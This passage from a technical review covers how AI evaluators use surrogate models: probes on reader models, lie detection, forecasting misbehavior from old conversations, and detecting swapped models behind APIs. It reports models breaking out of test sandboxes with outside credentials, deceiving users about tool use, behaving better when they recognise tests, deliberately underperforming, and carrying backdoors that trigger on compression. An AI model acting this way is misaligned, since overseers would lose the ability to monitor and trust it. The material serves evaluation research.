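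All of these results come from tasks with a few fixed answers. Free text has no single pair of tokens to compare, so measuring fidelity there would require a different score. The study also left out Claude and the GPT-5 models, which provide no log-probabilities. Even models that do provide them list only the most likely tokens. When GPT-4.1 gave "true" nearly all the probability, "false" was sometimes missing from the list, and the researchers had to exclude the case.

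If the target's log-probabilities are available, the auditor can remove sentences from the prompt and measure how the log-probabilities change, without using a surrogate. The auditor needs a surrogate for questions about internal computation, where the evidence for transfer is weaker. If log-probabilities are unavailable, the auditor could sample many answers to each altered prompt and count how often the answer is "true". This would take many more queries and reveal little when the answer is almost always the same.

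### Monitoring a closed model's text

Monitoring can require less of a surrogate. An evaluator can give a closed model's output to an open model, record the open model's activations as it processes the text, and use a probe to look for signs of trouble. A linear probe is a simple classifier with the score

w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations at one layer, and training on labeled examples sets the weights w and the offset b. The evaluator flags the text if the score is above a threshold.

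The reader's activations depend only on its own weights and the text it receives. A probe on those activations can therefore detect properties of the text, including those that take some knowledge to recognize, such as a false claim about history. It cannot detect information about the author that leaves no trace in the text.

Some of the best evidence for this approach comes from programs that insert material, such as a user's question or a document, into a prompt. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on an open model's attention to identify which insertions a model had used in its answer. It then ran the open model on the prompts and answers of other models, which it treated as closed.

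Their accuracy score gives equal weight to used and unused insertions, and labeling every insertion as used would score about 47. Across twelve pairs of models, classifiers that used the reader's attention scored an average of 0.4 points lower than those that used the author's own attention, with differences ranging from 4.2 points lower to 3.2 points higher. A reader's activations can be much more useful than its written judgment. With Qwen3-8B as the reader, the classifiers scored 83.2 to 85.3 on the other models' answers. When the researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether each insertion had been used, it answered yes about 99% of the time and scored only about 50.

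The tasks differ, so this success doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that attention hardly predicts attributions. Xu and colleagues asked only whether the output visibly reflected the inserted material, as judged by other models that read the text. Their classifier also learned separately from each attention head (one of many units that compute attention). Averaging the heads in each layer lowered its score by 6.6 to 13.7 points. All four models had 8 billion weights or fewer, so it isn't certain that these readers would do as well with the output of a leading model.

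#### Errors in detecting hallucinations and harmful requests

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, looked for the exact token at which a hallucination, or made-up claim, begins. They compared classifiers trained on Mistral-7B's own activations with classifiers trained on those of the much smaller SmolLM2 as it processed Mistral's text. The best classifier for each had similar error rates:

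| Activations used | False alarms among flagged tokens | Hallucination starts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (author) | 59% | 79% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B (reader) | 56% | 81% |

On a measure that covers all possible thresholds, the reader scored 0.242 and the author 0.221, while guessing would score 0.005. But the test contained only 57 points where a hallucination began, and two of the five classifier designs did better with the author's activations. The experiment therefore suggests only that a reader can do about as well as the author on this task. The monitor missed most hallucinations with either model.

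An open model can also process users' requests before they reach the target. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes that detect conversations with serious real-world consequences performed about as well as medium-sized language models that judged the text. The researchers recommend using probes as a first filter, since they take little compute, and sending doubtful cases to a model that takes more.

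A developer may want to keep using a probe after replacing the model it was trained on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to a distilled model and a chat model derived from each. The probes still worked on prompts from new sources, with AUROC changing by between −1.5 and +5.3 points, even though the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

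However, these probes also flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. If 1% of a million daily requests were like these, the probes would raise 2,900 to 4,200 false alarms a day. On the new prompts, the probes beat a classifier that used only the words by 3 to 20 points, so part of what they detected was alarming language. A monitor with this weakness can work on many models and still misclassify the same requests on all of them.

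Applying a probe directly to a closed model requires its activations, which outsiders don't have. They can still run the probe on an open model that reads the same text. This may be enough for judging requests, but it is less likely to be enough for judging whether the closed model is lying.

### Can a reader detect that the author is lying?

Suppose an evaluator asks two closed models whether they have a hidden goal, and both reply, "No, I don't," but only one is telling the truth. An open model that reads either exchange has the same activations, so no probe on it can distinguish the true reply from the lie. The difference lies in the closed models' weights or in instructions missing from the open model's input.

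Two models can have different activations even when they write the same words, so a probe on the model that wrote a text may be able to tell them apart. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can catch deception that a model doesn't put into words. *Caught in the Act* (2025) found that probes' accuracy at detecting deceptive arguments depended on the size of the model that wrote them. Probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models with more than 7 billion and exceeded 90% on reasoning versions.

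A model reading a response can detect deception that is visible in the text. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) trained probes on two models' activations as they judged whether responses were deceptive. The probes reached an AUROC of 92 to 96, compared with about 88 and 92 for the models' stated judgments. The labels came from another monitor's assessment of each response, not from a direct record of what its writer intended, so the experiment tested whether the models recognized deceptive text.

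How much a reader can detect also depends on how much context it receives. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes training examples in which a model makes the same factual statement after being told to act as either an honest or a deceptive person. A reader can tell the two cases apart only if it also sees the instructions. Outside monitors of commercial products often don't see the company's hidden instructions, and a tendency to deceive that comes from training won't be visible in any prompt.

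Student models have picked up traits from correct answers to ordinary questions, which suggests that longer texts may contain subtle traces of such tendencies. A reader might learn to recognize these traces if the evaluator had labeled examples from the target. But to label them reliably, the evaluator would need to know when the target was deceptive, which is what the evaluation is meant to find out.

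#### Why deception probes don't carry over easily

An evaluator might train a deception probe on an open model's own lies, then apply it to the open model's activations as it reads the closed model's text. But *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) notes that a model's internal state may differ when it chooses to lie and when it reproduces existing text. A probe that works on the open model's own lies could therefore fail on text from the closed model.

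Transferring a probe from one model to another is also difficult. Tsatsos describes earlier experiments in which MacDiarmid and colleagues used a direction in a model's activations to detect hidden triggers. The direction worked across models with different hidden goals if they shared a base model, but not across base models. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained a separate probe for each model it tested, even for models derived from the same base. The theorem linking identical outputs to linearly related internals doesn't solve this problem. It requires the outputs to match exactly, and an evaluator would still need the closed model's activations to find the linear map.

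Two systems could give the same deceptive answers when only one has an internal pattern that a probe could detect. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of a cache of ready-made responses. Some of the responses might look strategically deceptive, but the cache's internals would presumably contain no pattern that could help predict other lies. A language model with the same outputs might have such a pattern. Finding a "deception" signal in the surrogate therefore doesn't show that the target has one.

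Lie detection is unreliable even with full access to the model that wrote the transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) summarizes tests on seven kinds of lie, in which every detector did worst when the transcript alone couldn't reveal the lie, which is where access to the model's internals should help most. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight existing probes on models role-playing characters who say false things, and reports failures.

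Access to a model's internals doesn't always reveal more than a careful search through its outputs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes AuditBench, a test with 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, in which tools that used only inputs and outputs outperformed those that used internals. By contrast, Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

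Goyal and colleagues also trained lie detectors on four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, giving the detectors progressively more access. Access to one hidden layer mattered most, and adding more layers didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. An evaluator who can't get a closed model's weights could therefore ask the developer for activations from a single layer, which might be more useful for detecting lies than all the activations of an open surrogate.

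## Can an earlier or altered version stand in for the model being released?

The surrogate is often an earlier or altered version of the target, such as its previous release, a checkpoint from weeks before launch, a compressed copy, or whatever model an interface serves that day. Developers change something in each new version, so an evaluator needs to know whether the change affects the behavior being tested.

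### Predicting a new model's behavior from old conversations

OpenAI has measured how well one release predicts the next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) studied four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. The researchers took users' conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Automatic graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with each kind of misbehavior was the forecast for the new model. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real conversations with the new model to check the forecast.

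This method, deployment simulation, tests the target itself, but on conversations from its predecessor. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared it with two other forecasts. The first, a simpler one, uses the predecessor as a surrogate and assumes that each kind of misbehavior will stay as common as it was with GPT-5.2. The second uses "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, and covers nine of the 20 categories. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts included a change made to the method after the release. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to the real rate than each alternative.

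| Change in the real rate since GPT-5.2 | Simulation beat the predecessor's rates | Simulation beat challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.5 times | 3 of 9 categories | 2 of 5 categories |
| At least 1.5 times | 8 of 11 categories | 4 of 4 categories |
| All categories | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

The simulation beat the predecessor in only 11 of 20 categories. Its average score, based on how probable each forecast had made the observed counts, was no better than the predecessor's, although the researchers had predicted that it would be better.

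The first two rows differ partly because of how the categories were sorted. Using the predecessor's rate means forecasting no change, so if a rate triples, the forecast is wrong by a factor of three. Sorting the categories by how much they changed therefore also sorts them by the size of the predecessor's error. Still, the predecessor's rate was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 of the 20 categories, and nobody could have known which ones without testing the new model. When rates changed this much, the simulation correctly predicted whether they would rise or fall 84% of the time, while a forecast of no change gives no direction.

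#### Old conversations or an unrealistic test?

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on users' conversations with GPT-5.4. If the resulting rates differ from those on GPT-5.2's conversations, the change of conversations must be the cause. Any difference from the rates in the real product must come from the test environment, since the model and the source of the conversations are the same.

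The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was their use of different software from the real product's to generate replies, a mismatch they have since corrected. Even the target's own weights can therefore be a poor surrogate for the deployed product if the surrounding tools or settings differ.

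The two kinds of error can also cancel. If old conversations double the measured rate of some misbehavior and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right. The errors may not cancel for the next model, so an accurate forecast for one release is limited evidence that the method will work for another.

Realistic environments are harder to build for agents, because their work depends on files and services outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent. Without further help for the simulating model, a judge model shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%,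 about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

#### What the predecessor's conversations leave out

Deployment simulation can find only failures that the sampled conversations provoke. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing at least one case. A new model may also have tools that its predecessor lacked, and old conversations contain no requests that use them.

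The predecessor's rate also varies over time. For the typical category, rates varied more during one deployment than between releases, although OpenAI changed the models' system prompts and other settings during that time. The largest changes, though, came between releases. An evaluator who compares two versions using one week of data from each could mistake an ordinary fluctuation for a difference between the models.

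Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chats that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. On average, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more about 64% of the time. They are useful for roughly ranking risks, but not for deciding whether a small increase is real. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since its conversations were with OpenAI models.

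### Close relatives that behaved very differently

Most of OpenAI's rates changed gradually, but other pairs of related models have differed sharply on important tests. Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released about five months later, did so in 3.1%. Anyone using the older model as a surrogate would have overestimated the newer model's rate more than twelvefold.

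Using an earlier OpenAI model as a stand-in could have led to the opposite error, underestimating its successor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed. An infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth.

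The same two models looked much closer on shorter tasks. The table's first three rows come from the security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the fourth comes from OpenAI's tests of requests designed to get around refusals.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks, single tasks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws, single tasks | 85% | 100% |
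| Avoiding detection, single tasks | 51% | 52% |
| Refusing disguised requests for cyberattack help | 59% | 91.5% |
| Completed runs that broke into Zero Energy | None | 11 of 11 |

Small differences on short tasks can become large ones on long attacks. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that succeeds at 85% of steps will complete about 4% of attacks, while one that succeeds at 99% will complete about 82%. Real agents can retry, so this exaggerates the effect, but it shows why similar scores on short tasks are weak evidence that two models will perform similarly on long ones. Scores near 100% are even less informative, because the test is too easy to measure how much more capable the better model is.

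The Zero Energy result is limited evidence about the product. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network had no security team and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. With safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refuses more disguised requests than its predecessor did. The newer model is therefore more capable and better protected than Sol, so testing Sol in its place would have underestimated what the model can do and overestimated how often it complies with disguised requests.

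Checkpoints of a single model can differ too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an easier network attack at the institute in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later checkpoint completed it in 6. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the later checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had managed.

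### When two versions recognize tests at different rates

Two versions with equal scores can still behave very differently in ordinary use if one has more evaluation awareness, because a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test.

Different ways of measuring evaluation awareness give very different numbers. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labeled 98.9–100% of the records from standard tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also labeled 5.38% of the records from real conversations as tests. Without being asked, the model mentioned a test in its written reasoning in 1.2–26.8% of samples from alignment tests, which look for harmful intentions or cheating, and in 0.018% of real conversations. The rates for simulated deployment were much closer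 to those for real conversations than the rates for standard tests were, and all were within a factor of 2.6.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

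A model's statements about testing aren't a reliable guide to whether it recognizes a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes the institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An evaluator who counted only disclosures would have concluded that the newer model was less aware.

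To see how this affects a comparison, let a be the share of test scenarios that a model recognizes as tests. Let g be its rate of misbehavior in those scenarios and b its rate in the rest. Its measured rate is

s = a · g + (1 − a) · b.

Suppose an old and a new version both misbehave in 2% of test scenarios, and neither misbehaves when it recognizes a test, so g = 0. If the old version recognizes 20% of tests and the new one recognizes 90%, then b, the misbehavior rate when a model doesn't recognize a test, is 0.02/0.8 = 2.5% for the old version and 0.02/0.1 = 20% for the new one. In real use, where the models rarely suspect a test, the new version would misbehave about eight times as often, despite the equal test scores.

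By the same formula, awareness alone could produce a large drop in the Mythos comparison. If Mythos 5 never recognized the sandbox scenarios as tests, and Mythos 5.2 recognized 92% of them and always behaved well when it did, the rate would have fallen from 39% to 3.1% even if both models behaved the same when they suspected nothing. These are extreme assumptions, since a model that recognizes a test doesn't always change its behavior. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, yet another Claude model, Opus 5.5, had a rate of 3.3%, which suggests that awareness isn't the whole explanation. Still, Anthropic acknowledges that the increased suspicion makes Mythos 5.2's real-world behavior harder to predict.

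### What the European rules require

A company with several similar models may want to rely on one assessment for all of them. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice use it to comply with the AI Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* allows a company to compare a model with a "safe reference model" separately for each kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

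A reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, and the EU's AI Office must have received the report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve, without having gone through that assessment. In either case, the company needs enough information about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and it must have no other reason to think the risks unacceptable. The Code presumes that a company knows enough about its own models. For another company's model, the presumption applies only if the company using it has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.

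The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The company has looked for ways in which the new model could cause harm and doesn't foresee any that are materially different from those of the reference model.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin, on every relevant "light-weight" benchmark of general and risk-specific capabilities. The company may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
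- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk is higher.

The company must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and missing information. The exemption from outside evaluation covers only the risk for which the new model is similarly safe. If the new model is similarly safe for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for its most capable models.

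The benchmark condition makes it hard for a more capable successor to qualify. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber assessment could hardly have stood in for one of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% at exploiting software flaws, compared with Sol's 85%. The rule better suits a smaller model released alongside a larger one. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that shows that its largest model, Opus, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet.

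A less capable model isn't always safer. The benchmarks measure only capabilities, so they wouldn't reveal a greater tendency to break out of a sandbox. Only the third condition would cover that, and it applies to differences the company knows about or has reason to expect. A company that hasn't measured this tendency in both models may not know that they differ. A model could also score low by underperforming on purpose. The Code requires companies to use methods that minimize the risk of deception during evaluations, but a low score is evidence of safety only if those methods work.

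The Code also limits how long a comparison remains valid. If the reference model no longer qualifies, the company has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. Further training, new tools or more computing power when answering can require a new report if they materially change what the model can do or tends to do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed version.

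### Which version did the testers see?

Published assessments often combine tests of the released model with evidence from related models. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted organizations. They are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 for its main risk assessments. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. Because the underlying model is identical, tests of Mythos are strong evidence of what Fable could do if someone got past its extra safeguards. Measuring how well those safeguards work requires testing Fable itself.

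Evaluators who test a model before release may see an unfinished version. METR (2026) published its findings on Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the day Anthropic released the model. But the findings dated from September 23 and came from a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". METR judged the snapshot a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. If Anthropic trained the model further in the seven weeks before release, the findings may understate what the released version can do.

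Evaluators also use earlier models as a baseline when time is short. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, half of what the European Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on what it already knew about previous models. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the model generally outperformed an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit, so METR concluded only that the results fitted the existing trend. Comparing versions is a reasonable way to estimate how much capability changes between them, but GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra show that a steady trend on some tasks can coincide with a sudden jump on another.

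Companies also use earlier models as evidence about a new model's dispositions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier Claude models makes it unlikely that newer ones are severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone noticing. Millions of real conversations with earlier models are better evidence about ordinary use than any test could be. But the argument depends on successive models being alike in ways no one can observe directly, and the report lists sudden changes with scale and underestimated evaluation awareness among its limitations. The good record of earlier models is weak evidence if the newer model is better at hiding a bad disposition.

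Earlier models can also supply attacks. OpenAI used regression testing on GPT-6 Astra, retrying jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to make sure they no longer worked. This shows whether developers have fixed known weaknesses, but it can't rule out new ones, particularly if the developers trained the model on the same attacks.

### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

Evaluators who query a model through an interface may not know which version they are testing. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators need continued access to one fixed version, because otherwise nobody can repeat their tests. The problem is worse with resellers and other companies that host models. *KBF* (2026) points out that these companies can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model. They can also quantize the model, storing each weight less precisely. Using 4 bits per weight instead of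 16 cuts the memory needed for the weights to about a quarter.

Most methods for detecting a substitution compare the suspect interface with a trusted source of the same model. *KBF* looks for factual questions that the genuine model answers consistently but a cheaper one gets wrong, so that wrong answers reveal a substitute. Its questions are harmless, so an interface is less likely to block them, and it can generate new ones if the old ones become known.

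*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares whole distributions of answers. Suppose an auditor collects 99 answers to a prompt from a trusted copy of the model and one from the API, then ranks all 100 by a numerical score. If the API is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If its answers cluster near the top or bottom across many prompts, something has changed. This test was the best of three at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to break a model's safeguards. But none of the three could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, two of the models tested.

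A provider can make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of queries needed. Let ε be the share of queries that go to the substitute, q the chance that one of the substitute's answers gives it away, and δ the acceptable chance of missing the substitution. Each query reveals the substitute with probability εq, so by the same arithmetic as for rare disagreements, the number of queries needed is

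m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

If a tenth of queries go to the substitute and 30% of its answers give it away, an auditor needs about 100 queries for a 95% chance of detecting it. If only 10% of its answers give it away, the auditor needs about 300. For compressed models, this percentage depended heavily on the model and the questions. When it is no higher than the genuine model's false-alarm rate, a single suspicious answer is only weak evidence of substitution.

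Results on real providers are similarly mixed. *API-TAIL* (2026) tested whether 200 queries were enough to detect substitution of 10% of answers. Detection succeeded between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the prompts, with false alarm rates between 0.2% and 6.9%. The setting with perfect detection also had the highest false alarm rate, so an auditor using it would wrongly accuse about seven of every 100 honest providers.

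Safety benchmarks can also help detect whether a model has changed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied a method from educational testing to 192 language models. The method estimates properties of each question, such as its difficulty, and uses them to infer a model's traits from its answers. About ten well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on several benchmarks, and the method could detect some cases where the model behind an interface had changed. An evaluator could therefore run a short test at the start and end of a longer evaluation to check for such a change. But the method summarizes models by a few broad traits, such as how strictly they refuse, so two models with the same traits could still respond differently to particular requests.

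Light compression is hard to detect, which suggests that a lightly compressed copy's ordinary answers closely resemble the original's. This partly supports using the copy as a surrogate, but it doesn't show that the two would respond alike to attacks or rare requests. The copy may also be broken. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) documents compressed models in public collections that don't work, and if such a copy fails a dangerous task, that isn't evidence that the original would fail too.

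*Broken on Arrival* also cites research in which attackers made a model that turns malicious only when someone compresses it. An evaluator who tested the full-precision version would miss the malicious behavior that users of the compressed version would get. Evaluators should therefore test the exact file that people will use when a model comes from an untrusted source.

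## How can a surrogate be checked before its results are relied on?

If a surrogate fails a test, the evaluator can try the same input on the target, the model people will actually use, even with very few queries. If the surrogate passes, there is no failing input to try, so the result is informative only to the extent that the surrogate is likely to share the target's flaws.

### What a clean result is worth

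Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a target has a certain flaw, such as obeying instructions hidden in a document. Let s be the chance that the surrogate has the flaw if the target does. If the target doesn't have it, the surrogate still has it 5% of the time. The test always finds the flaw in a surrogate that has it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the target has the flaw after a clean result is

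0.1 · (1 − s) / (0.1 · (1 − s) + 0.9 · 0.95),

and after a positive result it is

0.1 · s / (0.1 · s + 0.9 · 0.05).

| Chance that the surrogate shares the flaw (s) | After a clean result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |

A clean result from the better surrogate cuts the estimated risk to about an eighth, while a clean result from the worse surrogate barely changes it. But a positive result from the worse surrogate still quadruples the estimated risk, and the evaluator can then check the target directly.

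Testing the same surrogate more thoroughly can't reduce the risk below 1.2% or 7.6%, because those figures already assume a test that finds every flaw the surrogate has. If the test finds the flaw only half the time, a clean result from the better surrogate leaves a 5.9% risk. Adding a second surrogate helps if the two miss different flaws. If two of the worse surrogates miss flaws independently, clean results from both leave a 5.7% risk. Two copies trained on the same ordinary text would probably both miss a hidden trigger, so the second would add almost nothing.

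An evaluator can estimate s, the share of the target's flaws that the surrogate also has, by testing the surrogate for flaws already found in the target. If the surrogate has nine out of ten of them, s could still be as low as 55%, and a clean result would then leave a risk of about 5% that the target has the flaw being tested for. Known flaws may also be easier to reproduce than undiscovered ones, which would make the estimate too high.

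The surrogate must also usually lack the flaws that the target lacks. Some open models are vulnerable to almost any jailbreak. If such a surrogate has the flaw 90% of the time when the target does and 85% of the time when it doesn't, a positive result raises the probability that the target has the flaw only from 10% to 10.5%, and a negative result lowers it to 6.9%. Kaur makes the same point about attack methods. A result is informative because of the gap between the two rates, so a high success rate alone doesn't make an attack a good test.

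Kaur also shows that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a failure. Suppose an evaluator sends 520 prompts to find out whether a model's rate of harmful answers is 0.1% or 0.05%. One harmful answer multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54, and a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, so the failure is stronger evidence. But if the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the higher one should produce about five harmful answers. A clean result then divides its odds by about 14, and even a single harmful answer is evidence for the lower rate. The extra weight of a failure therefore matters most for rare flaws and for claims that a model can't do something at all, which one reproduced failure refutes.

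### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long faced a similar problem. A trial that waits for patients to have strokes or die takes years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, instead. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that 20–78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and the definition.

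Drugs for irregular heartbeats are a well-known example of a surrogate failing. Research in the 1980s had linked frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack to a higher risk of death (Lauer, 2018, *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints*), and drugs such as flecainide and encainide suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial enrolled patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then gave them either the drug or a placebo. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (Journal Watch, 1991).

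The extra heartbeats helped predict who would die, but removing them with these drugs did not save lives. Accordingly, Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), require that a treatment's effect on the surrogate reliably predict its effect on the outcome, because a correlation between the two is not enough. Similarly, a surrogate model might refuse much the same prompts as the target, but a new safeguard might increase refusals in the surrogate and have no effect on the target.

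In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice turned this requirement into formal criteria, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate endpoint and T the true outcome. The main criterion is that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S),

so once we know S, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about T. The surrogate must also help predict the outcome, and any effect of the treatment on the surrogate must come with an effect on the outcome. The heart drugs violated the main criterion because they affected survival by some route other than the extra beats.

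Evidence against a surrogate also applies only to the kinds of cases tested. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) argues that doctors extended the trial's result to kinds of heart disease it had not covered. Similarly, an evaluator who finds that a surrogate misjudges cyberattack requests hasn't shown that it misjudges medical ones.

### Calibrating a surrogate against the target

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) adapts this theory to language models. It considers companies that want to test product changes on models imitating users instead of on real users, so the model is the surrogate and people are the target. The same mathematics applies when one model stands in for another.

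Let W record whether some change is in place, such as a new safeguard. Let X be the known features of a prompt, Y the target's result and Y* the surrogate's. The evaluator first collects both results on a set of prompts and estimates the calibration function

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*],

which is the target's average result when the surrogate's result is y*. They then run only the surrogate on new prompts, with and without the change, convert each result using μ and compare the averages.

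The method relies on two conditions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that once we know X and Y*, knowing whether the change is in place doesn't help us predict Y. Comparability means that the relationship between Y* and Y is the same on the new prompts as on the calibration prompts, and that the calibration prompts included ones like the new prompts.

Suppose a safeguard cuts the surrogate's rate of harmful answers from 40% to 20%. In the calibration data, the target gave harmful answers to 30% of the prompts that the surrogate answered harmfully, and to 5% of the others. The calibrated estimate of the target's rate is 0.4 · 0.3 + 0.6 · 0.05 = 15% without the safeguard and 0.2 · 0.3 + 0.8 · 0.05 = 10% with it. A 20-point drop in the surrogate's rate therefore predicts a drop of only 5 points in the target's.

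Now suppose the safeguard works less well on the target, so the 5% is really 10% when the safeguard is in place. Surrogacy then fails. The target's true rate with the safeguard is 14%, so it has improved by only one point.

An evaluator who has some of the target's results with the safeguard in place can detect this with what Persson and colleagues call a falsification test. On average, the target's actual results should equal the calibrated predictions, both with and without the safeguard. In this example they differ by 4 points with the safeguard, which is more than three standard errors on 1,000 prompts, so the evaluator would reject the calibration. A surrogate that passes may still fail on a later safeguard that works differently.

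Persson and colleagues also derive a bound for cases in which the new data differ from the calibration data. If the calibration function itself still holds, the change in the estimated effect is at most

2B(TV₀ + TV₁),

where B is the largest size an outcome can have. TV₀ and TV₁ measure how far the new data differ from the calibration data, without and with the change, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If each answer counts as 1 when harmful and 0 otherwise, B is 1, and a distance of only 0.1 in each group allows an error of 40 percentage points.

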